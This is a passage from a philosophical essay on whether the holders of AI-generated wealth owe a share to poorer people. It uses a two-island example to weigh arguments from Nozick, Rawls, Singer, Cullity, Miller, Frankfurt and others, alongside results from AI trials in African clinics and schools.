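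The comparison with forced labour is also weaker when the money comes from luck. Suppose A's people work exactly as hard as they did before the find. A tax of 10 on the additional 900 still leaves them with 990 for work that used to earn them 100, so it is hard to see whose labour the tribunal is taking. Nozick's comparison is stronger for engineers who spent years on the search, though some of their gain was luck too.

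Rawls would add that being a means in his sense involves having less so that people who are already better off can have more. After the transfer, A's people would still have 990 each while B's people would have 20, so A's people wouldn't be means in this sense. But this doesn't explain why they should accept the transfer. Rawls argued that fellow citizens should accept having less because they all depend on cooperating with one another, and he can't say this about A and B.

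Others reply that the ban on using people has exceptions. Kerstein thinks strong moral reasons can sometimes outweigh it, and many people would agree that we may use one person to save a million from a nuclear war. If so, a small tax that saves many lives on B is surely permissible, even if it does use the people who pay it. This reply gives much weaker support to a tax that raises B's people from 500 to 505, because it depends on how much good the money would do.

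Kant thought that a state may tax the rich to support the poor, so he can't have believed that all such taxes use the rich merely as means. Sticker notes that the passages people usually cite permit these taxes but don't require them. Those passages are also about a state and its own people, and no state includes both A and B. A's government could tax its citizens and send the money abroad, perhaps after a vote, but Nozick would say that the majority was using the citizens who voted against it, since they would be paying for a purpose they had rejected.

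## Cheap transfers: when helping costs the giver almost nothing

A simpler reason for A's people to help is that they could do the people of B a great deal of good and hardly notice the loss. This reason doesn't depend on who owns the windfall or whether anyone is using anyone else. Kant's duty of beneficence leaves A's people free to choose whom they help and when, but some later philosophers think it is wrong to refuse help when the giver gives up so little.

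### Singer's two principles

The best-known defence of this idea is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972). Singer wrote it in late 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, but donors had given only about £65 million in total. Britain had given £14.75 million, while its share of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde already exceeded £275 million.

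Singer's strong principle is that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. His weak principle is that we ought to prevent *very* bad things whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Both explain why someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since a child's death is very bad and muddy clothes matter very little.

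Neither principle contains a condition about luck, trade or shared institutions. Singer thinks it makes no difference whether the person we can help is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away. He also thinks our duty is no smaller when other people could help but don't. Suppose £5 from everyone who can afford it would be enough to look after the refugees. That would limit each person's duty to £5 only if everyone else actually gave.

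The strong principle requires us to keep giving until another gift would cause us as much suffering as it would relieve, which Singer accepts would leave a donor almost as poor as a refugee. The weak principle lets us stop earlier, though he thinks it still rules out buying new clothes just to look well dressed. He prefers the strong one. In a later postscript replying to the philosopher John Arthur, he agreed that the weak principle is too easy to avoid, because someone could regard being fashionably dressed as morally significant without being obviously irrational. A person on A could regard a second house the same way.

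### Extraordinary good at minor cost

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want an argument that doesn't depend on act consequentialism, the view that we must always do whatever has the best overall results. Their premise is only that people who can do extraordinary good with little sacrifice should do it. They argue that developers of advanced technology are often in this position, because they could do something very significant for humanity by sharing the technology's benefits widely. It would therefore be wrong for them not to share those benefits.

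This is close to Singer's weak principle, but it covers doing good as well as preventing harm. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that the claims it supports have no cap, so they continue after people's basic needs are met. That seems right, but the benefit must still be extraordinary, so the argument weakens as B gets richer.

One objection is that the cost isn't minor, because advanced AI takes so much money and effort to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that it is still minor relative to the potential gains. A simpler reply also applies to A, whose people have already built their AI, so what matters now is how much they would lose by sharing it. The objection has more force before anyone builds the system, because investors who expect to give away most of their returns may not invest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think well-designed institutions could secure a return for inventors and still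 spread the benefits. That is easier to believe if developers give away 1% of their returns than if they give away half.

### What makes a cost small

On this reply, we should weigh a loss against the gain it brings about. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Ashford's *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003) for this idea. Contractualists think an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether a woman on A could reasonably reject a principle of helping depends on how what she would lose under it compares with what a man on B would lose without it. If she would lose a holiday and he would lose a child, her objection looks weak. Ashford argues that, as the world is now, contractualist duties to help are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. She adds that a plausible utilitarianism would be much less demanding in a better world, whereas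 contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any world we could realistically bring about.

Richard Miller thinks that how much the giver loses matters in itself, however much good the help would do. *Miller's Tale* (Slater 2021) examines his Principle of Sympathy. On this principle, we should respond to other people's need up to the point where any greater concern would put us at significant risk of making our own lives worse, and we needn't go further. Giving up a trivial pleasure doesn't make a life worse in Miller's sense, but abandoning a worthwhile goal, such as learning to appreciate music, does. He thinks the principle is compatible with respecting everyone equally, because equal respect is not the same as equal concern. A father can respect a stranger's child as much as his own and still be more upset when his own falls ill.

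Slater objects that people with expensive goals would owe very little under the principle. Someone whose goal is to explore every capital city would be allowed to spend tens of thousands of dollars on her next trip, even if the money would treat more than 5,000 people for neglected tropical diseases for a year. He also thinks the principle is too harsh on poorer people who become unexpectedly successful.

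A's people are in this position. On the day of the find, their goals are still those of people who live on 100, so they could give away most of the other 900 without abandoning anything they care about. Ten years later, once they have grown attached to ocean racing and large art collections, they could give away much less. It would be odd if they could reduce what they owe by getting used to being rich.

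We can decide whether A should make a small transfer without settling this dispute. One per cent of a large income is a minor cost whether we compare it with B's gain or consider its effect on the lives of A's people. The two views lead to different conclusions only for larger sums.

### Denying that we owe strangers help

Some philosophers think A owes B nothing even when A would lose almost nothing by helping. Narveson (2004), in *Welfare and Wealth, Poverty and Justice in Today's World*, argues that a rational morality for everyone has to be built on everyone's interests, which he thinks include substantial freedoms but not substantial entitlements to other people's help. He also thinks the world's poor have less developed technology, which free trade can fix, and aren't like the victims of a disaster. He concludes that rich countries should remove trade barriers rather than be required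 to give aid.

Narveson's point about trade is a good reason for A to let B buy its AI services, but a weaker reason against giving, since people with 10 can't buy much and A could both trade and give. His point about interests seems to allow small entitlements. If none of us knew whether we would be the person in the pond or the one walking past, we would all gladly accept a few muddy clothes in return for being rescued. Someone who thinks morality has to benefit people as they actually are could reply that A's people know they aren't the ones in the pond and will never need B's help. But then, if B were too weak to resist, morality would also give A's people no reason to leave B's people alone, which few of us can accept.

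Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, sketches a similar view, on which nobody has a duty to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken it on. He also questions whether our intuitions about such duties are good evidence. If they aren't, the pond case gives little support for a duty to aid. But we also rely on intuitions when we judge that people may keep what they have earned, so anyone who sets intuitions aside needs other support for that judgment.

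### What 1% of A's income would do

To compare A's loss with B's gain, we need an assumption about how much money improves a life. A common one is that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, so going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Welfare is then the logarithm of income. If each person on A gives 10 to a person on B, the results are as follows:

- A falls from 1,000 to 990 and loses ln(1,000/990) = 0.010.
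- B rises from 10 to 20 and gains ln(20/10) = 0.693.

B's gain is about 69 times A's loss. Before the find, the same gift would have taken A from 100 to 90, a loss of 0.105, and B's gain would have been less than seven times that loss. Suppose we have to help only when we would do at least ten times as much good as harm. Then A had no duty to make this gift before the find but has one now. The find created the duty by making the loss of 10 matter much less to A, even though nothing changed on B.

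These figures assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. If it rises with the square root instead, B's gain is only about eight times A's loss, and the gift narrowly fails the ten-to-one test. But on that assumption, doubling the income of someone on 10 does no more good than raising someone else's from 1,000 to 1,085, which is hard to believe if 10 is too little to eat properly.

### The hundred-and-first person

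After the first gift, A still has 990, and another 10 would still do far more good for B than for A. Cullity (1994) explains why this is a problem in *International Aid and the Scope of Kindness*. He uses $D for a sum so large that we may refuse to pay it to save one life. Suppose a donor has saved a hundred people through small gifts that total $D, and can save one more for another small sum. That person needs help as much as the others did, and it's hard to see why the money she spent on them should count against him. So it seems she has to keep giving until saving one more person would cost her so much that she could permissibly let a child drown in front of her rather than pay it.

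Cullity later wrote a book on the subject, *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004). Brand-Ballard's review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence* describes a choice between two ways of counting. An *iterative* approach treats each person in need as if they were the first. An *aggregative* approach takes account of what the donor has already given. The choice makes a large difference to what A owes, as does the way we measure cost:

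| When A may stop | A's income | B's income | Share of A's income given |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it has given 1% in total | 990 | 20 | 1% |
| When the next unit would do less than ten times as much good as harm | 918 | 92 | 8% |
| When its gifts as a whole would do less than ten times as much good as harm | 712 | 298 | 29% |
| When the next unit would do no more good than harm | 505 | 505 | 50% |

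With logarithmic welfare, a unit of money matters ten times as much to B as to A when A has ten times B's income, so A may stop at 918 if it applies the ten-to-one test to each unit. If it applies the test to all its gifts together, it must give more than three times as much, because the first gifts do enough good to make up for later ones that do much less.

An absolute limit works the other way round. If A never has to give more than 1% in total, it can stop once it has given that much. If the 1% limit applies to each gift separately, A can always make one more, and after 68 gifts the islands are equal. Someone who wants an absolute limit to protect A therefore has to explain why past gifts count, which the hundred-and-first person disputes.

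Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, argues that letting people give extra weight to their own interests doesn't avoid the problem, provided they must still prevent a catastrophe when the sacrifice is trivial. The ten-to-one test already lets A's people count their own welfare ten times. They give up only 8% of their income under it because B is the only poor island. If there were ten islands like B, the same test would bring A's income down to 550, and if there were a hundred, to 182.

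Another suggestion is that nobody has to do more than their fair share. Suppose A's people together owe B enough to double its income, but only one in ten of them gives. On a fair-share view, such as Liam Murphy's, each giver still owes only 10. According to Brand-Ballard, Cullity replies that when some people drop out, the rest must divide the remaining work. Each giver would then owe 100 and lose 0.105, while ten people on B would gain 0.693 each, so their combined gain would still be about 66 times the giver's loss.

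Cullity does think the duty to help has a limit, which depends on what we would be helping people to do. We can have a duty to help a stranger with something less than survival. If we could reunite him with a dear friend just by passing on some information, it might be wrong not to. But we have no duty to help him get something he wants if it would be wrong for him to have it. If morality required everyone to give almost everything away, it would be wrong for most people to spend time and money on their own friendships and projects, so no one could have a duty to help them with those interests. Since we plainly can have such duties, morality must allow people to pursue these interests.

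Brand-Ballard isn't persuaded. A drowning man's friendships can still be a reason to save him, even if he should have spent less time with his friends and more on helping others, because leaving him in the pond won't make anybody more generous. Even if Cullity's argument works, it protects friendships and personal projects, which A's people presumably already had when they lived on 100.

Even the strong principle allows a practical limit on giving. The table assumes that A keeps producing 1,000 however much it gives away, but Singer pointed out that a country that gave away 40% of its output might slow its economy so much that it gave less in total than if it had given away 25%.

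### Whether luck or cheapness does the work

So far, B's people have been unlucky and helping them has required little sacrifice. We can change one of these conditions at a time to see which supports the duty.

Suppose first that B was once as rich as A and its people lost everything on a foolish bet they all chose to make. A luck egalitarian would no longer call their position unfair. But 10 from A would still double their income and cost A only 1%, and most of us would pull a man out of a pond even if he had jumped in for a dare. Not everyone agrees, and Cullity lists the claim that poor countries are responsible for their own plight among the objections that anyone arguing for aid has to answer. In his postscript, Singer took seriously the idea of refusing aid to countries that do nothing to slow their population growth. His reason was that such aid would not prevent famine in the long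 run, not that people who had chosen badly deserved to starve.

Now suppose that B's people are poor through luck just as bad as before, but the sea is so dangerous that A has to spend 500 for every 10 it delivers to B. A's income would fall to 500, and A would lose 0.693, as much as B would gain. Still, few people would say that A must halve its income to double B's. On the ten-to-one test, A may refuse once the cost of delivering 10 rises above about 67.

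The duty still holds when the recipient's poverty isn't due to bad luck, but it weakens when helping costs the giver more, so it depends on the low cost of helping rather than on luck. It also depends on need. If B had 500, a gift of 10 would help B only about twice as much as it hurt A, however easily A could send it. Luck may still affect whom to help first. If A could help only one of two equally poor islands, and one of them had gambled its money away, many people would choose the other.

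It is less clear whether B has a claim to a cheap transfer. Singer argues that giving is a duty rather than charity. On his view, A would be wrong to keep the money, but that doesn't show that A wrongs B in particular. He also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who went further and held that whatever a person has in superabundance is owed "of natural right" to the poor. A child drowning in a pond does seem to have a claim on the only person walking past. If A is one of ten rich islands that could each help B, and none has done so, B's people have a complaint, but it's harder to say how much of it is against A.

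### Which benefits of AI are cheap to pass on

Each gift of money adds to the giver's costs, but once A's engineers have trained a model, they can copy its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, for almost nothing. An *open model* is one whose weights the developer publishes, so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing a model for a hundred islands costs hardly more than publishing it for one. The developer may lose paying customers, but people who live on 10 would have paid little anyway. Danger may be a greater concern, since nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. If that risk is serious, A can keep the weights private and offer the model as a service instead.

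Each use of an AI service costs something, but a short written answer costs little, and companies already offer free versions of their chatbots. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that markets have spread some consumer AI widely without a special effort to share it. They doubt that markets alone will be enough, because the conditions for benefiting are so uneven. Poorer regions need investment in the infrastructure to run AI, and applications that developers design with the people who will use them.

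The mobile phone is an encouraging precedent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite research on low-income countries in which phones improved livelihoods, education and public health, without many of the difficulties of other kinds of aid. But phones needed masts, which someone had to build. Connections, power and local staff also cost money in every new village, partly because A can't copy staff such as nurses.

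### Trials of AI services in poorer countries

Field trials give some idea of what a cheap service can do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on a study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, conducted in partnership with OpenAI. The study tested a tool that checks a clinician's decisions during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, handled by clinicians with and without the tool, and independent doctors looked for errors in the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda alone, that would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

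Fewer errors on paper don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Korom and colleagues stress that the results depended on fitting the tool into clinicians' routines and actively encouraging them to use it. The model was probably the cheapest part of the service, and it would have achieved little without the clinics, computers and trained staff that Penda already had.

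Results in schools are also promising. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel et al., 2024) tested a mathematics tutor with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana. Pupils used it over WhatsApp, a messaging service that works on basic phones and slow connections. Some schools added two half-hour sessions a week for eight months, while the others kept their ordinary lessons. Scores grew by 0.37 standard deviations more in the schools with the tutor, at a cost of roughly $5 per pupil. Because the study covered only 11 schools, differences between them could explain part of the gain.

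*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. Secondary school students practised English with a chatbot for six weeks, and their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. The programme cost about $48 per student, nearly ten times as much as the tutor in Ghana, but it was still one of the more cost-effective ways to improve learning. Students who started with better marks gained more.

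Access to AI can also do harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues report a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave some owners an AI adviser over WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference, but owners whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, and those whose businesses were struggling did worse. If A sent B an adviser like this one, it might harm the people with the strongest claim to help.

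All of these trials used models well behind the current best, so they may understate what a current model could do. But better models don't remove the cost of phones, classrooms and staff. AI help may be nearly as cheap as pulling a child out of a pond when the person already has a phone and a teacher, but the AI is only a small part of the cost of helping someone who has neither.

### When abundance makes everything cheap

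A giver who became rich enough could easily afford even expensive help. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make this argument in the paper where they also propose compensating people for risk. They think superintelligence could make the world economy so large that a minute fraction of its resources would give everyone a very good life. Many human wants are, in their term, *resource-satiable*, meaning that a limited amount of resources is enough to satisfy them. They think we should satisfy a wide range of these wants, including basic welfare for everybody, if it becomes possible to do so at so little cost.

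Suppose A's income rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With 1% of its new income, A could raise B's from 10 to just over 1,000, which is more than A had after the first find. B's gain would be about 459 times A's loss. A could build the masts, train the nurses and send the money as well. Even someone who accepts Miller's view, or who thinks nobody has to give more than 1%, would have to agree that A can afford this. If A promised to share before it knew whether it would become so rich, the promise would be cheaper still, since A may never have to pay.

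This argument depends on the forecast behind it. If AI makes its owners merely very rich, ending poverty will still cost them a noticeable amount. Abundance also does much more to reduce B's poverty than to narrow the gap between the islands. After giving away 1%, A would have about 99,000 and B about 1,000, so A would be almost as far ahead of B, in proportion, as it was after the first find.

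## What the holders of AI wealth may keep, and when claims run out

Even if helping B would cost very little, the people of A may answer that the windfall is theirs. They could say that they got it fairly, that they worked and took risks for it, that nobody will invent anything if inventors have to give away the proceeds, and that they should look after their own poor first. These are good reasons for A to keep a lot, but it is harder to find one that lets A keep everything while B has 10.

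### Nozick's theory of ownership

Nozick thought that the richest Crusoe owes the others nothing and that taxing people can be a way of using them. Both claims depend on his theory of ownership, which Eric Mack sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. On this theory, whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they got it, whether by taking something nobody owned, receiving it from someone who was entitled to it, or recovering it after a theft. If every step was fair, the resulting distribution is fair too, however unequal it is.

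Nozick's best-known example starts from whatever distribution of income you think is just. A million basketball fans then pay 25 cents each to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. The fans were entitled to spend their quarters as they liked, so it is hard to see what would make the result unjust. Someone who stayed at home had no claim on the fans' money before the game and doesn't seem to gain a claim on Chamberlain's money after it. The founder of an AI company could likewise argue that if the people of B had no claim on the subscribers' fees, they have no claim on the founder's fortune.

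Rawls answered that income comes with conditions that everyone knows in advance. If Chamberlain knew the tax rate before he played, a tax on the $250,000 takes nothing he was entitled to. Mack doubts this settles the matter, because a government always trying to do the most for the worst off will have to keep changing the rules as circumstances change. Rawls's answer also doesn't help B much, because the islands had no common rules when A made its find, and A's people couldn't have known part of it would go to B.

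The example is also weak because it assumes a just starting point, which real fortunes may lack. Nozick accepted that most property has violence and fraud in its history. He suggested that justice might therefore require rough payments to groups who are probably worse off because of past wrongs, funded by taxes on groups who are probably better off. We stipulated that A's history is clean, but an AI company whose investors, land and minerals have long histories can't assume the same, even if Nozick's theory is correct.

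### The condition that others not end up worse off

Nozick adds a condition that he adapted from John Locke. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argues that nobody gains full ownership of an unowned thing if others end up worse off because they can no longer use it. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave. Nozick thinks the owner's rights never extended that far, so the emergency doesn't override them.

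The condition is easy to meet, though. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may sell it only on his own terms, because he hasn't made the chemicals scarce. Nozick also imagines someone who finds a substance "in an out-of-the-way place", discovers that it treats a disease, and takes the whole supply. Other people are no worse off, because without him they wouldn't have had the substance either. A's find is very similar. B had 10 before it and has 10 now, so A meets the condition without sharing anything.

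Later losses might not count either. If A starts selling cheap goods made by its AI and ruins B's weavers, Nozick would treat this as ordinary competition, which his condition doesn't cover. The condition would apply if A bought up all the fuel that B's people need to stay alive.

But Nozick also thinks that an owner's rights may shrink over time. The more time passes, the more likely it is that someone else would have found the substance, so he suggests there might be limits on leaving it to one's heirs. For the same reason, he thinks a patent should last only about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention independently, and that anyone who does invent the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it.

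If B's people would have made the same find in thirty years, A's exclusive right to it should run out after about thirty years. Likewise, if a company's rivals would have matched its AI model within a year, its exclusive right should last about a year. If B builds its own AI, A has no right to stop it. Libertarians also disagree about whether anyone can own an idea, as C4SIF's *Nozick on Intellectual Property* (2026) documents. If nobody can, B's people may copy A's design as soon as they see it. These limits on A's rights don't oblige A to send money or teach B how to use the design, but they leave B with more than "A owes B nothing" suggests.

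The condition is easy to meet because Nozick compares B's position only with what it would have been if nobody had taken the thing, not with what B would have under a rule that let finders keep nine tenths and share the rest. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise a more basic difficulty. If A's people own the find, everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and we need an explanation of how A's people could create that duty for strangers just by picking something up. Nozick doesn't give one. As Mack points out, he never states what makes an acquisition fair and relies on readers' intuitions instead. Those intuitions may well support A's right to keep most of what it found, but intuitions about who owns a fish or a hut are weaker evidence about a find that makes its owners a hundred times richer than their neighbours.

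Nozick's theory also leaves open whether A's people ought to give without being forced. *Nozick on Appropriation* (Cohen, 1985) describes libertarianism as the view that others may never force a person to help, but a libertarian on A could still think her neighbours behave badly if they send nothing.

### Effort and risk

Even luck egalitarians can accept that A's people may be entitled to some reward if they worked for the find. The risk they took justifies a large reward but not an unlimited one. Suppose each searcher staked 50 on a one-in-ten chance of success. A prize of 500 would let them break even on average, and a prize of 1,000 would make the search an excellent bet. But the find raises their income by 900 every year, so after two years they have received nearly twice the larger prize.

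The appeal to risk is also odd, because people who searched just as hard and found nothing took the same risk, and hardly anyone thinks the winners should pay them for it. We usually reward success, which depends partly on luck.

The Central Claim rules out only *exclusive* benefit, so it allows people to keep some rewards for their effort. This fits most people's views about effort, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how much they must share. A's people could accept the claim and offer B 1%, while B's people could accept it and ask for 40%.

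### Incentives to invent

The argument from incentives is that A's people may not look for the next invention if they expect to lose most of what they gain from it. B's people have reason to care about this only if they will get a share of that invention. Suppose A is certain to make another find worth 900 per head if it may keep everything. If it has to give B 5%, the chance falls to nine in ten, and if it has to give half, the chance falls to one in twenty. B can then expect nothing under the first rule, 40.5 per head under the second and 22.5 under the third. B's people should prefer the 5% rule to the 50% rule, but they have no reason to prefer the rule under which A keeps everything. Incentives can therefore justify giving B a small share, but they can't justify to B's people giving them nothing.

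The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much sharing would discourage AI developers. The effect may also change as AI improves. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider a future in which machines can do all the work that people do now. They think society would no longer need to encourage hard work and entrepreneurship by letting people keep most of what they earn. But taxes on capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets, would slow growth more than they do today, because growth would depend on how much people save and invest. The reason to let the rich keep their money would then be that they invest it.

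Trammell and Patel think taxes on large inheritances would do less damage than other taxes on capital. People tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and around half of the money they leave is unspent because they died sooner than they had planned for. Taxing inheritances also fits the argument about effort, since the heirs didn't build anything.

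### Putting compatriots first

A's government might accept that the owners of the windfall should share it, but say they should share it at home. Many people on A may have lost their jobs to the new AI, and it seems reasonable to help them before strangers.

The political philosopher David Miller has defended a view of this kind. As Nils Holtug summarises it in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, we owe our fellow nationals equality but owe outsiders only a sufficient share. Holtug examines Miller's reply to a familiar argument for global equality, that nationality is morally arbitrary and so shouldn't affect how much people get. Miller maintains in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that calling nationality arbitrary begs the question. This seems right as far as it goes. Nobody chooses their parents either, but most of us think that parents may do more for their own children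 than for others. A luck egalitarian has to show that nationality is different, and the fact that nobody chose it isn't enough to show this.

But special duties at home are a reason to do more for compatriots, and don't by themselves show that A may do nothing for B. Suppose A's people count a benefit to a compatriot ten times as much as the same benefit to a stranger. By the ten-to-one test, they should still give until A has 918 and B has 92. To justify keeping everything, they would have to count a compatriot about a hundred times as much as a person on B, and few defenders of partiality would go that far.

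Miller doesn't. According to a summary of Miller (2008), in *National responsibility and global justice*, he thinks nations are responsible for their collective decisions, to an extent that depends on who controls their politics and on outside constraints. But he also thinks justice requires that everyone in the world have basic human rights, meaning the conditions for a minimally decent life. This requirement doesn't depend on how much other people have. If 10 is too little for a decent life, B also has a claim under Miller's view.

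Some people would add, following Rawls, that money from abroad does little for a country with bad institutions. Armstrong (2021), in *Domestic institutions, growth and global justice*, replies that growth isn't all that matters. Money paid directly to poor people can make them more secure and give them more bargaining power against their own government, even if the government cuts its spending on them by the same amount, leaving their incomes unchanged.

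### The right to share in the benefits of science

Miller's minimum is a *capped claim*, a claim to help that ends once a set level is reached. The argument from human rights is another, and it has a basis in international declarations.

Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that Latin American delegates championed this clause because they thought economic development required access to science. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. The article also protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific work, so a company could cite it to defend its profits.

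Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument requires a technology to be either necessary for securing essential goods or the best feasible means of doing so. A drug that stops an epidemic is necessary if nothing else will work. Other technologies may be the best feasible means, because foreign aid often comes with conditions and reforming institutions can take decades.

They concede that AI doesn't yet pass the stricter test for most of its uses, because people can learn to read and recover from malaria without it. It may pass in a few cases, such as predicting extreme weather, and in more if AI becomes as basic to medicine and schooling as electricity is now.

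Two views of human rights differ about who should act first to provide the technology. On an *institutional* view, each state is responsible for the people who live in it, and if B's government can't do its job, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. On an *interactional* view, everyone has the duty directly from the start, including companies and individuals. If B's government has failed and no other rich island exists, A has a duty to provide the technology on either view.

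The claim ends once B's people have what they need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see this as a limit on the argument, since their own thesis is supposed to hold even in a world where everyone's rights are met. But they point out that what counts as a decent life depends partly on what the technology of the time makes possible. Nobody in 1800 had a right to antibiotics, for example. If AI makes much better health care and education possible, people may come to have a right to those too. A's discoveries could therefore raise the level that B's people can claim, even if B's own position stays the same.

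### When people have enough

*Sufficientarians* think justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level doesn't matter in itself. Harry Frankfurt defended this view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He thought people who object to inequality are usually objecting to some people having too little. He also argued that equality can be disastrous. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units, everyone dies if each gets four, but an unequal division can save eight.

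Frankfurt meant, roughly, that a person has enough when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. This is more than barely enough to survive, so a sufficientarian can set the level quite high.

Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) reaches a similar conclusion with an example in which fine wine can go either to a few rich residents of Beverly Hills or to a much larger number who are richer still. On the priority view, the benefit matters a little more if it goes to the less rich group. Crisp finds this absurd. He thinks we give priority to the worse off out of compassion, and nobody feels compassion for a rich person just because others are richer.

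Critics object that any fixed level will be arbitrary. If 300 counts as enough, a person at 299 has an urgent claim and a person at 301 has none, though their lives are almost the same. A sufficientarian could reply that claims fade gradually, but then it is less clear why they should ever disappear. Luck egalitarians object that if one child can expect a comfortable life and another a magnificent one only because of where they were born, this is unfair however comfortable the first child is.

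Crisp's example doesn't quite answer them, because the residents of Beverly Hills differ by only a few bottles of wine, and presumably some worked harder than others. We need a case where everyone has plenty but the gap between them is enormous and due to luck.

### Owning galaxies

Trammell and Patel describe how such a gap could arise. In the past, capital and labour depended on each other. An extra hammer is of little use without a worker to swing it, so when the rich bought more machines, the returns on those machines fell and wages rose. In developed countries, the owners of capital have received between 20% and 40% of national income, and workers the rest. If AI and robots can replace workers entirely, more machines will no longer raise wages, and the owners' share could approach 100%.

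Income would then be about as unequal as ownership, which is already very unequal. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect that inequality would keep growing, because the rich save more and have access to better investments. Without a heavy and progressive tax on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines replaced human labor, or to their heirs.

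If their argument is right, countries like B will find it harder to catch up. Poor countries have usually done so by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. If workers are no longer needed, importing equipment will stop helping, and each country's relative income will depend mostly on how much capital it had at the start. Selling natural resources wouldn't make up for this, since resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

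When Trammell and Patel published the essay, Patel described the likely result as the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". The essay takes no position on whether an equal distribution would be best, but explains what people would have to do to achieve one.

In his reply, *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the scenario makes little sense, because he sees no reason to expect that humans would still own the capital or control the future once AI could do everything better. *On Owning Galaxies* is similarly sceptical that property rights would survive. But even if the scenario came true, Mowshowitz wouldn't mind the inequality. He would be delighted to live on $10 million a year in peace, with an end to ageing and disease, even if somebody else had the Andromeda galaxy.

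This is close to Frankfurt's view, and I suspect many readers will share it, or at least find it hard to pity the man with $10 million. However, Mowshowitz holds it only on the condition that political life is stable, and he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. He also requires that someone support people whose work is worth nothing. He thinks a very small tax would be enough for this, if somebody could still collect it. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* tells worried readers that they will be fine even if a few oligarchs own everything, and mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. They may be fine, but people who depend on one man's pledge are in a weaker position than people with a right to what they need.

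A commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that the universe contains a finite amount of usable energy, which living things need to stay alive. If twenty people own 99% of it and don't share, everyone else will run out far sooner, perhaps after 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The commenter compares this to rich people taking all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter. To the people dying in the year 100 billion, it would seem as unfair as any other early death. The comparison seems strange only because both numbers are too large to imagine.

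Whether a sufficientarian has to agree depends on how we measure "enough". If people must have enough at each moment, the claim returns when the energy runs out, and the owners of the galaxies ought to share. If having had a long and good life is enough, the claim ended long ago. Crisp suggested that eighty years of high-quality life may be enough for anyone. This view is defensible, but someone who holds it should probably also say that a healthy eighty-year-old today has no claim to a cheap medicine that would give her another twenty years, and that is much harder to accept.

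The owners could also help others while giving up very little. If they gave up 1% of what they have, everyone else's share would rise from 1% to 1.99%, enough for everyone else to live about 199 billion years instead of 100 billion. The tradeoff is the same as in A's first gift to B, which cost A 1% and doubled B's income.

Even Nozick's theory may not protect the owners completely. Nozick thought an owner's rights might shrink as it became more likely that others would have found the resource by themselves. At first, nobody else could have reached a distant galaxy, but over 100 billion years others might have.

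### B at 500 and A at 50,000

Now suppose B's income has risen to 500 and A's to 50,000, and the islands are still unconnected. A has a hundred times as much as B, as it did after the first find, but the gap has grown from 990 to 49,500. B's people eat well, live in good houses and can see a doctor.

If 500 is above the relevant level, the claims based on human rights, Miller's minimum and Rawls's duty of assistance have all ended. Frankfurt would then have no objection left, while Nozick had none even below that level. Claims based on trade or contribution don't arise because the islands have neither traded nor worked together.

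A luck egalitarian objects even more strongly than before. Equality would now give each island 25,250. But B's people are now like the Crusoe who merely has fewer luxuries than the others, and many of us will sympathize with them less than when they had 10.

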